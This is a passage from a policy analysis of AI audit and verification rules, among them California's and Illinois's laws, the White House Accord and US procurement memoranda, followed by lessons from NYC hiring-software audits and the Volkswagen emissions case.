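Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California. Such an audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It therefore mostly covers how the company runs itself, and an auditor could complete one without prompting a model.

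A registered auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. The auditor can't negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or accept an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier, stricter draft barred auditors from working for a client within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the enacted rule, an auditor could apparently finish a favourable report and start talking to the client about a job within days, as long as the two had not discussed it before.

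Anyone may report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules because their state board already regulates them.

The register will list who is allowed to sell audits, but it won't show how good they are at auditing. According to Citizen Portal, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". A supporter from the Transparency Coalition compared AI auditing with financial auditing, which he said businesses could not work without. Financial auditors, however, check a company's books against agreed accounting rules.

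California has made audits mandatory for one kind of AI product, companion chatbots. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires their operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits of whether they comply with the law (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Auditors have fairly definite things to look for, such as age checks and default limits on how long a child can chat.

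### Illinois and the proposals elsewhere

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027, and large developers must have a yearly audit from January 2028.

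The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks, recommends improvements, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. As in California and New York, the developer writes that framework itself. If Wren's maker sets a lax threshold and keeps to it, the auditor will report that it followed its framework. The required audit does not cover whether the threshold was sensible.

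The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact from both versions, and the permitted reasons include trade secrets and security. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the act gives no state body an explicit right to read it. DLA Piper mentions no protection in court for a company that passes. A report of non-compliance could help the state seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat.

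Virginia has so far only ordered a study. SB 384, enacted in 2026, directs state officials to evaluate whether an IVO framework would be feasible and what effect it would have. A pilot in Connecticut and HB 628 in Ohio also concern independent verification. In October 2025, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that similar bills would soon appear in other states. Axios' *Bill spotlight* describes these bills as offering protection from some legal risk in return for certification.

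US Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, says the bill would license competing verification organisations and hold them and the AI companies to one standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom wants officials to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill is not law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

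| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must have an audit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September; in force from January 2027 | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September; register due by January 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September | Operators of companion chatbots |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July; audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers |
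| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted; officials to study the idea | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; not law | Nobody yet |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September; voluntary | Six companies have promised one |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

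The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

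The auditor examines the company's controls, which cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should also stop models from getting into other people's computer systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House describing the auditor's role more broadly, as "to monitor model safety". An audit that finds the controls working is evidence that the company would notice a dangerous model. It is weaker evidence that the model is safe, and the White House's wording blurs this distinction.

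The accord sets no criteria for the audit. Each company will write its own minimum standards, and may do so a month after hiring the auditor, so one company's audit could be far more demanding than another's. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which might eventually narrow the difference.

If the auditor finds problems, its report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes them. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, so a company that ignored its auditor would be breaking a promise but not a rule. The report could still matter in a lawsuit. If Wren's maker had signed, and its auditor had warned the board that nobody was following up complaints in Spanish, Vega's lawyer would want a copy of that warning. Shareholders might also demand an explanation from directors who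 had read it and done nothing.

### The case for independent verifiers

Supporters point out that legislators don't know how to test a language model and can't rewrite a statute every time the models change. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* would have governments set the outcomes they want and leave specialists to work out how to measure them, so that tests could be revised as soon as they stopped working. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Freedman contrasts this with "freezing a single test into law". China's unchanged pass marks are an example of what worries Freedman.

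The argument for legal protection is that it encourages companies to take part in outside assessments. An assessment costs money, may delay a release and creates a written record of the product's flaws that an injured customer's lawyer can later use, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company against having one. A presumption of reasonable care gives the company something in return. If the assessor demands more care than the company would otherwise have taken, fewer people get hurt. Freedman told Axios that certification would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard", without removing risk altogether.

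This argument has force in Vega's case. If an assessor had insisted on testing household advice in Spanish, he would probably never have been injured, and most people would prefer that to having a strong legal case. But the argument holds only if the assessor asked for more than the company was already doing. Otherwise, the company would gain legal protection without any benefit to the public.

Fathom's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which tested consumer products throughout the twentieth century, but it supports the case for a safe harbour less than Fathom suggests. The "underwriters" were insurers who supported the laboratory in its early years. They wanted strict tests because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Under the first draft of SB 813, people like Vega, who had no say in choosing the certifier, would have borne most of the harm from a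 careless certificate.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

In both California and Illinois, the developer hires its own auditor. Suppose two firms offer to assess Wren for the same fee. One would test it in five languages and give its red-teamers a month, and the other would send 520 prompts in English. If either pass brings the same protection in court, Wren's maker has little reason to hire the first firm. California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't change this, because both fees are fixed. The lenient firm still benefits from passing Wren, because the company hires it again the following year.

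This problem gets worse as the legal protection gets stronger. A buyer comparing two voluntary seals can ask which is harder to earn, and a jury can hear that one auditor's review was cursory. A safe harbour gives all valid certificates the same protection, so the market would tend to supply whichever was easiest to get. When California gave up the safe harbour, it also removed most of the reason to shop for a lenient auditor.

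Supporters can answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. The first draft of SB 813 let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified product caused significant harm. The enacted law has the agency consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports and doubtful competence when it writes its rules on suspension. Losing its designation would be a heavy penalty for a firm that does nothing else. But a rare harm may take years to appear, and by then it may be hard to tell a careless auditor from an unlucky one. A model with a rare fault will often get through 520 prompts without showing it, even if the auditor is honest.

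Accreditation, in which an authoritative body vouches for auditors, is the usual reply to doubts about them. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 would let an organisation become an IVO without accreditation, a minimum level of experience or any independent validation of its methods. Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, similarly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. A firm could help to design a company's controls, agree to a narrow scope for the assessment and then approve the controls, and customers might take the result as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships and explain their methods, and other professionals to review the quality of their work.

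Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors and some dishonest ones, but the developer could still choose the most lenient accredited firm. Having a regulator assign the auditor and bill the developer would address this more directly, but it would add bureaucracy and might match auditors to products less well.

Many of the people who comment on these rules have money at stake. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, so a rule that favoured accredited assessors would bring it business. Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which discloses the writer's interest in its title, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, supported California's register, as Werner's *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*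 (2025) reports. The Business Software Alliance speaks for companies that would be audited, though its members include EY, an accounting firm, as well as OpenAI. OpenAI took the other side from the Alliance and backed both of California's bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and auditors know better than most how an audit can go wrong, but they also gain from rules that keep cheaper rivals out.

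Anthropic, a developer, has published terms under which outside evaluators would make their reviews public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the June 2026 framework, under which an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer and would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models. The evaluator's review would say where it disagreed and whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The developer could protect confidential information but could not otherwise block publication. This is much more open than Illinois's law, which lets the developer redact the auditor's report, or the accord, which sends the report to the board. An auditor that can publish criticism has more to lose by being lenient, because other experts can see what it missed.

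Even a fully independent auditor needs criteria to audit against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best with a defined set of expectations, and called California's laws a small step towards one. The Business Software Alliance would wait for international standards. The drawback of waiting is that companies are releasing models now, and auditors can do useful work before the criteria are settled if they report exactly what they tested and what they found. A court can weigh such a report as evidence, but it should be much slower to presume from it that the developer took reasonable care, because there is no agreement yet on what reasonable care in building a language model involves.

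## Evaluation results as conditions of government purchase

A court decides whether a developer was careful after an injury, but a public buyer can check much of this beforehand by withholding payment until the supplier provides the evidence it asks for. The buyer can also run its own tests on the system its staff will use. Whether officials do so depends on the purchasing rules, the contract and, often, whether anyone on staff knows how to test a language model.

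### From tender to renewal

The benefits office that bought an assistant running on Wren considered a test result only once, when it asked suppliers on a form whether their product held a safety certificate. If the office treats a yes as a condition of eligibility, it excludes any supplier that answers no, and a supplier that answers yes gains nothing from more thorough testing. The office could instead have awarded points for evidence when scoring bids, say ten out of a hundred for results in its three working languages. Suppliers would then have a reason to produce better evidence, but somebody would have to read it and defend the marks to a losing bidder.

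The contract can fix the model version, require notice of changes and give the office a right to test. Before paying, the office can run an acceptance test, for example by giving the assistant several hundred past cases that experienced staff have already decided. After launch, staff can check a sample of its answers every month, and at renewal the office can use the results to decide whether to keep the product.

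The evidence improves as the purchase goes on. At the tender stage, the supplier provides it, and it usually describes a model in a laboratory. An acceptance test covers the office's own system, including its files and web search. But the office has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should secure the right to run the later tests while suppliers are still competing for the contract.

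Even expert buyers can accidentally sign away the right to test an AI product. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school with its own AI committee and specialists in AI governance. It was about to license a new AI product when it noticed a clause prohibiting any "test or review" of the system. The company removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard wording that nobody had thought about, in which case other customers have probably signed it.

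### What US agencies have to test

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI that US federal agencies follow. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers how they buy it.

OMB's M-25-21 contains the firmest duty to test. It sets minimum precautions for "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it affects diagnosis, treatment or the allocation of care under public insurance. An agency must test a high-impact system in conditions that reflect real use before deploying it, and must monitor it after launch. The agency must also write an impact assessment and have it checked by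 an internal reviewer who is independent of the project. If a system falls short, the agency must stop or pause it unless it grants a waiver. National Law Review notes that the agency must publicly report and justify any waivers.

A vendor's certificate can't replace this work, but an agency can avoid it by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. The definition depends on whether the system's output is a principal basis for a decision. An assistant that recommends refusing a claim would very likely qualify. But if the supplier describes the same assistant as a tool for summarising files, the agency might never test it, even if staff in practice accept whatever the summary implies.

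M-25-22 mainly protects the agency's ability to test. Ho and colleagues explain that contracts must allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, and must not stop an agency from sharing the vendor's test procedures and results internally. The memorandum also calls for quality-assurance surveillance plans, which set measurable outcomes and describe how officials will check them during the contract. The law school's clause would therefore have conflicted with federal rules if a federal agency had accepted it for a high-stakes system.

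### Neutrality on paper

In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the third memorandum (M-26-04), from OMB's director, tells agencies how to apply them. It covers every language model an agency buys, whatever the use, except national security systems and models under free open-source licences.

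Memorandum M-26-04 requires an agency to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar summary, guides for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Model cards often contain test scores, but the memorandum doesn't specify which tests they should report or what score is good enough. The agency may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests and benchmark scores, the instructions built into the model, or details of changes that a reseller has made. The agency has to judge from this material whether the model complies, and the memorandum doesn't require it to test a model it is buying.

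Agencies should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor can lose a contract over a biased model even though it didn't have to submit a bias test to win it. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need only amend "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* argues that agencies relying on vendors' self-evaluations pass the problem of self-certification down the chain. Forum AI wants independent certifiers to test models on thousands of politically contested questions. It works on measuring political bias, so such a rule could bring it business.

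The criticism is fair, but a compulsory test of neutrality might be worse. Experts are much less likely to agree on what a neutral answer about abortion would be than on whether a model has given the wrong date for an election, and an official pass mark would let whichever administration wrote it decide what counts as neutral. China's test, which has 400 compulsory questions on "socialist core values", is an extreme example. Asking for documents leaves more room for disagreement, as long as officials don't treat a complete set of documents as proof that the model is neutral.

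M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The other two memoranda are also easier to withdraw than a statute, and they replaced Biden-era versions that were barely a year old.

### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has turned some of these aims into contract terms. Its clause 552.239-7001 took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes a formal rule. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. The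 clause takes precedence over the vendor's terms of service, so an agency that clicks "I agree" on a page forbidding tests keeps its rights under the clause.

The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the government can test the system as the vendor has deployed and configured it for its users, and that the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools for this. A demonstration on a separate copy of the model would provide little evidence of how the deployed service behaves.

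The clause also covers replacement of the tested model, which undermines many certificates. Before a vendor withdraws or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If the vendor finds that a change has made answers noticeably less truthful or weakened the safeguards, it must tell the agency within seven days and describe how it evaluated the change. The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, so a vendor that doesn't look for problems won't have any to report.

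Many agencies buy through a reseller that doesn't control when the developer retires a model. Such a reseller only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. For example, according to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. If a reseller had taken all five business days to pass on that notice, the agency would have had 54 days left to arrange and run its tests.

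Thirty days is enough only if the agency already has test cases. Suppose an office has 400 old claims with known correct outcomes, and the current assistant gets 5% of them wrong. If the new version gets 7% wrong, that is 28 errors instead of 20, which could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that decline, the office would need about 2,200 claims for each version. It would need fewer if both versions judged the same claims, but someone would still have to collect them and check the answers.

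GSA softened the clause after two rounds of comments. It removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" and now requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first. Vendors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Her worry is reasonable, because a vendor can't prepare for an assessment without knowing what the assessor will count as a failure, and the government can suspend the product without waiting for an answer.

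| Rule | Must the agency test the model? | What the vendor has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on use | Yes, before deploying high-impact AI | Nothing directly; the duties fall on agencies |
| M-25-22, on buying | It must keep the ability to test and monitor | Access and data, as the contract requires |
| M-26-04, on neutrality | No | Four kinds of document, and more on request |
| GSA clause | No, but it may | Access for tests, notice of changes, test methods on request |

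An agency that buys a chatbot to draft routine letters can apparently follow all four rules without sending it a test prompt before signing the contract.

### A certificate for the company

The benefits office's form would also have accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages its AI. Like any management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001 requires policies and internal reviews. The company must also assess how its AI systems affect people and write a "statement of applicability" recording which of the standard's controls it has adopted and why it left out the rest. Under the control on verification and validation, the company defines how it will test its systems and what criteria it will apply, but the standard sets no minimum score. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

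A certificate's scope often lists products, so the certificate is easy to mistake for a product certificate. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 covers how Amazon manages four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use language models from several developers. A hurried official could wrongly conclude that Bedrock, or even the models on it, had passed a safety test.

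OMB's guidance avoids this confusion. M-26-04 does not include an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its four required items or in its longer list of optional ones. The documents it lists are mostly about the model and how the vendor has set it up, so they are closer to what an agency needs to know, although the vendor writes them.

A buyer can still make good use of the certificate by asking for the statement of applicability, and then for the test reports that the company's own procedure should have produced for the version on offer. A well-run company should find them quickly, and if the company can't, the buyer has learned more than it would have from the certificate alone.

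### Ohio's "green check"

Schools and hospitals buy a lot of software but seldom employ anyone who can evaluate a language model. Supporters of independent verification organisations expect these buyers to be among the first to look for the organisations' approval. In March 2026, Lauren Wilson of Fathom testified to an Ohio House committee in support of HB 628, which would make verification voluntary. She said public school systems and health-care purchasers might prefer vendors with a verification mark, which she called a "green check". Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI under HB 628* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing, records no vote on the bill.

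Wilson spoke for an organisation that wants the bill to pass and, as far as the summary shows, presented no survey of buyers, but her prediction is plausible. A school district choosing between two homework tutors would find it hard to explain to parents why it had picked the one without the mark. If enough districts reasoned like this, vendors would need verification to sell to schools, even though no law required it.

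The preference could do some good, because a vendor that wants school contracts would have to let an outsider examine its product. But as with the tick on the benefits office's form, a district couldn't tell from a green check whether the assessor had tested the tutor with children's questions. Under the draft Wilson described, verification would also give the developer a rebuttable presumption in court, so a district that insisted on the mark might make it harder for a pupil's family to sue the developer later.

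### The argument from existing law

Ho and colleagues at Stanford think public buyers should evaluate AI for as long as they use it, and that US law already gives federal agencies most of the authority they need. They argue that benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits cannot show what difference a system makes. A benchmark may show that a diagnostic tool is accurate, but a hospital needs a comparison group without the tool to learn whether patients do better once doctors have it.

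The argument for making evaluation results a condition of government purchase rests on laws that mostly predate language models. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 makes agencies set goals, choose several indicators for each, and report results against them. The Evidence Act of 2018 makes agencies plan evaluations of their significant programmes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchases, requires plans for a major acquisition to describe how the agency will test what it buys. It also lets agencies demand a prototype before they commit to a full order, and makes contractors keep evidence that what they supply meets the contract.

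They build on these laws to propose a scheme in which the evaluation effort rises with the stakes. Every AI project would have performance measures, reported each year. Contracts for more consequential systems would also include continuing quality assurance, perhaps with an outside evaluator paid by the vendor. The most important systems would go through a pilot or a randomised trial, in which staff or cases are randomly chosen to get the AI.

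A trial in Colorado shows the value of a comparison group. Researchers from Stanford worked with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor on an AI tool that helps staff establish the facts of benefits claims. Results looked better than in earlier years, and the staff who used the tool liked it. In a normal pilot, that would have been enough to judge the tool a success. The researchers had expected it to save time, but the randomised comparison showed that it didn't. There was some sign that it made different reviewers' decisions more alike, which could matter a good deal to claimants. An office that had bought the tool to clear a backlog would have been disappointed, and without the trial it might not have known why.

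The legal part of the argument is convincing. An agency that can inspect a delivery of boots should also be able to inspect an AI system that helps decide who gets a pension. But authority to evaluate doesn't oblige an agency to evaluate well, and the article itself provides much of the evidence against expecting too much from these laws. Agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 didn't mention AI. For a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, the department reported beating its target on every measure. The measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not the rate of false alarms.

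Officials could satisfy a new AI evaluation rule by measuring whatever looks good. Ho and colleagues want high-impact AI to count automatically as significant under the Evidence Act, and performance goals to include measures of the AI itself. They also suggest that Congress or OMB make "no testing" clauses unenforceable in contracts for AI that affects rights or safety. This last proposal would cost little and be hard to evade, because it depends on a judge reading a contract rather than on an agency's enthusiasm. Having the vendor pay an outside evaluator is less promising unless the agency chooses the evaluator.

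They answer the objection that this would slow innovation by arguing that evaluation makes vendors compete on demonstrated results instead of marketing claims. That is probably true of large contracts, but for a small office buying one licence, a proper trial could easily cost more than the product.

### Forty offices and one test

Even big departments struggle to staff evaluation. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 employees, has fewer than five people working full-time on it. M-25-21 gives small agencies some relief. For example, only the 24 largest agencies have to publish an AI strategy, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. But small agencies must still test high-impact AI, and their claimants can be harmed as badly as those of larger agencies.

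Sharing the work is the obvious remedy. It saves money and gives a tighter estimate of how often a model answers harmfully. If 40 offices each send a model 500 harmful requests and see no harmful answers, each can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%, by the rule of three. If they pool their work, send 20,000 different requests and again see no harmful answers, the bound falls to 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. This assumes that the requests are independent and that every office uses the same model version and settings. Offices that buy the same product through the same GSA contract have a fair chance of meeting the second condition.

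US government agencies already reuse each other's security assessments of cloud services. A vendor goes through one assessment under a programme called FedRAMP, and a 2022 law requires other agencies to presume that the assessment is adequate for their purposes. Each agency still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use. Agencies have much less to share on AI evaluations so far. M-26-04 provides for a repository of best practices and sample contract terms, but not of test results. The agency that paid for an evaluation could also be unable to share the results, because M-25-22 protects only "internal" disclosure. Ho and colleagues want OMB to clarify that this includes disclosure to independent evaluators working for the agency. Contract terms that also allow disclosure to other agencies would help.

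The United States also had a shared evaluation team, GSA's Office of Evaluation Sciences. From 2015, it completed more than 120 evaluations for different agencies, partly with academics on temporary assignment, but it no longer exists under the second Trump administration. A team like that could have run the pooled test and lent small agencies the expertise to do the rest.

England's National Health Service divides the work of assessing digital health products, including those that use AI, between supplier and buyer, and American agencies could do the same. Suppliers complete the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a common set of questions on clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use, and their evidence is meant to serve any NHS buyer. But clinical safety has two standards, one for the manufacturer and another for the organisation that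 deploys the product. A hospital therefore can't rely entirely on the manufacturer's safety case and has to consider what could go wrong on its own wards.

NHS organisations have often repeated each other's checks, which burdens both them and small suppliers. In July 2025 the UK government announced "innovator passports", which would let a product that one NHS organisation has assessed thoroughly spread to others without a fresh assessment. The passports should save a lot of duplicated work on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether the supplier encrypts its data. Extending them to questions whose answers vary between hospitals would be a mistake. A tool that reads X-rays well in Leeds may do worse in a hospital with older scanners, and staff there may rely on it more heavily because they are short of radiologists.

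The benefits office could divide the testing the same way. It could take the fraud and malware results from a shared test of the exact version of Wren it is buying, and spend its own few days of testing on its three languages, its claimants' files and the web search. Some offices should also repeat part of the shared test, because if the central testers' grader missed half of the harmful answers, all 40 offices would have the same false result.

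## What happened when tests became legal requirements: hiring audits, cars and implants

Other products had to pass tests long before language models were sold, and some of the passes misled people badly. The four cases in this section went wrong in different ways. New York City required audits of hiring software without defining a good result. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the emissions test. Some carmakers strengthened mainly the side of the car that testers crashed. No law requires that crash test, which American insurers pay for, but manufacturers redesign their cars to do well in it. A French maker of breast implants held a certificate that depended largely on its paperwork.

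### New York's audits without a pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that screens applicants with such software must get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

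US regulators have long used a ratio of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no limit, so an employer complies by publishing its ratios, however bad they are. Many people thought the law required more, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes early news reports that companies would have to prove their software free from racial and gender bias.

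In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to half an hour on each employer. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other factor. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same product, and an outsider can't check which one is covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

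Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 complies with the city's law, but it gives a lawyer evidence for a federal discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

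Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This can be reconciled with the earlier figure because each audit reports many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count. Some low ratios in small groups will also be due to chance. Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.8 was 28% if those applicants resembled the known ones, but could be 70% if they all belonged to whichever group was being compared.

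Auditors may use artificial test data when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, which gives no information about the software. Another auditor marked tools as "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

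### What the averages hid

Local Law 144 also lets employers rely on data pooled from many companies that use the same product. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications that software from one vendor, pymetrics, assessed between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and the software recommends some applicants to the employer. Overall, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

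The result was different when the researchers looked at each job separately, as US guidelines on discrimination do. Of the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a statistically significant difference. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to those positions. The pooled figure was correct, but it combined jobs that applicants compete for separately. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could produce equal rates overall.

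An average over the whole hiring process can hide just as much. At a public employment agency in Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed the applicants through each stage and found five disparities. One, with a ratio of 0.786, was in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs.

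### The comptroller checks the checkers

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

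The department relied mostly on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but with a hotline this unreliable, it would have seen little evidence either way.

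The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly and to consult the city's technology office, but not to study why so few people complain or to look for violations before receiving a complaint. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but they conclude only that enforcement could improve if the department does what it promised.

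### A car that recognised the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car emitted no more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, about 43 milligrams per kilometre. In the test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. Regulators and buyers took a pass to mean that the car would be about as clean on the road, and Volkswagen advertised its cars as "clean diesel".

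In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary roads. The research organisation that commissioned the work, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), expected diesel cars sold in the United States to set an example for Europe. The Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in laboratory tests. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which showed that diesel technology could meet it in ordinary driving.

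Regulators ran their own tests and pressed Volkswagen for an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The software was in about 482,000 American cars and 11 million worldwide. In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, much of it on buying back or repairing cars.

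Nobody had systematically compared the road emissions of European diesel models until the scandal, according to ICCT's *Road tested*, which then compiled results for 541 cars. TU Dresden (2025) reports that NOx emissions from new diesels had risen for a long time while the legal limits fell. Cheating software explains only part of this, because manufacturers could also legally tune engines for a gentle laboratory test.

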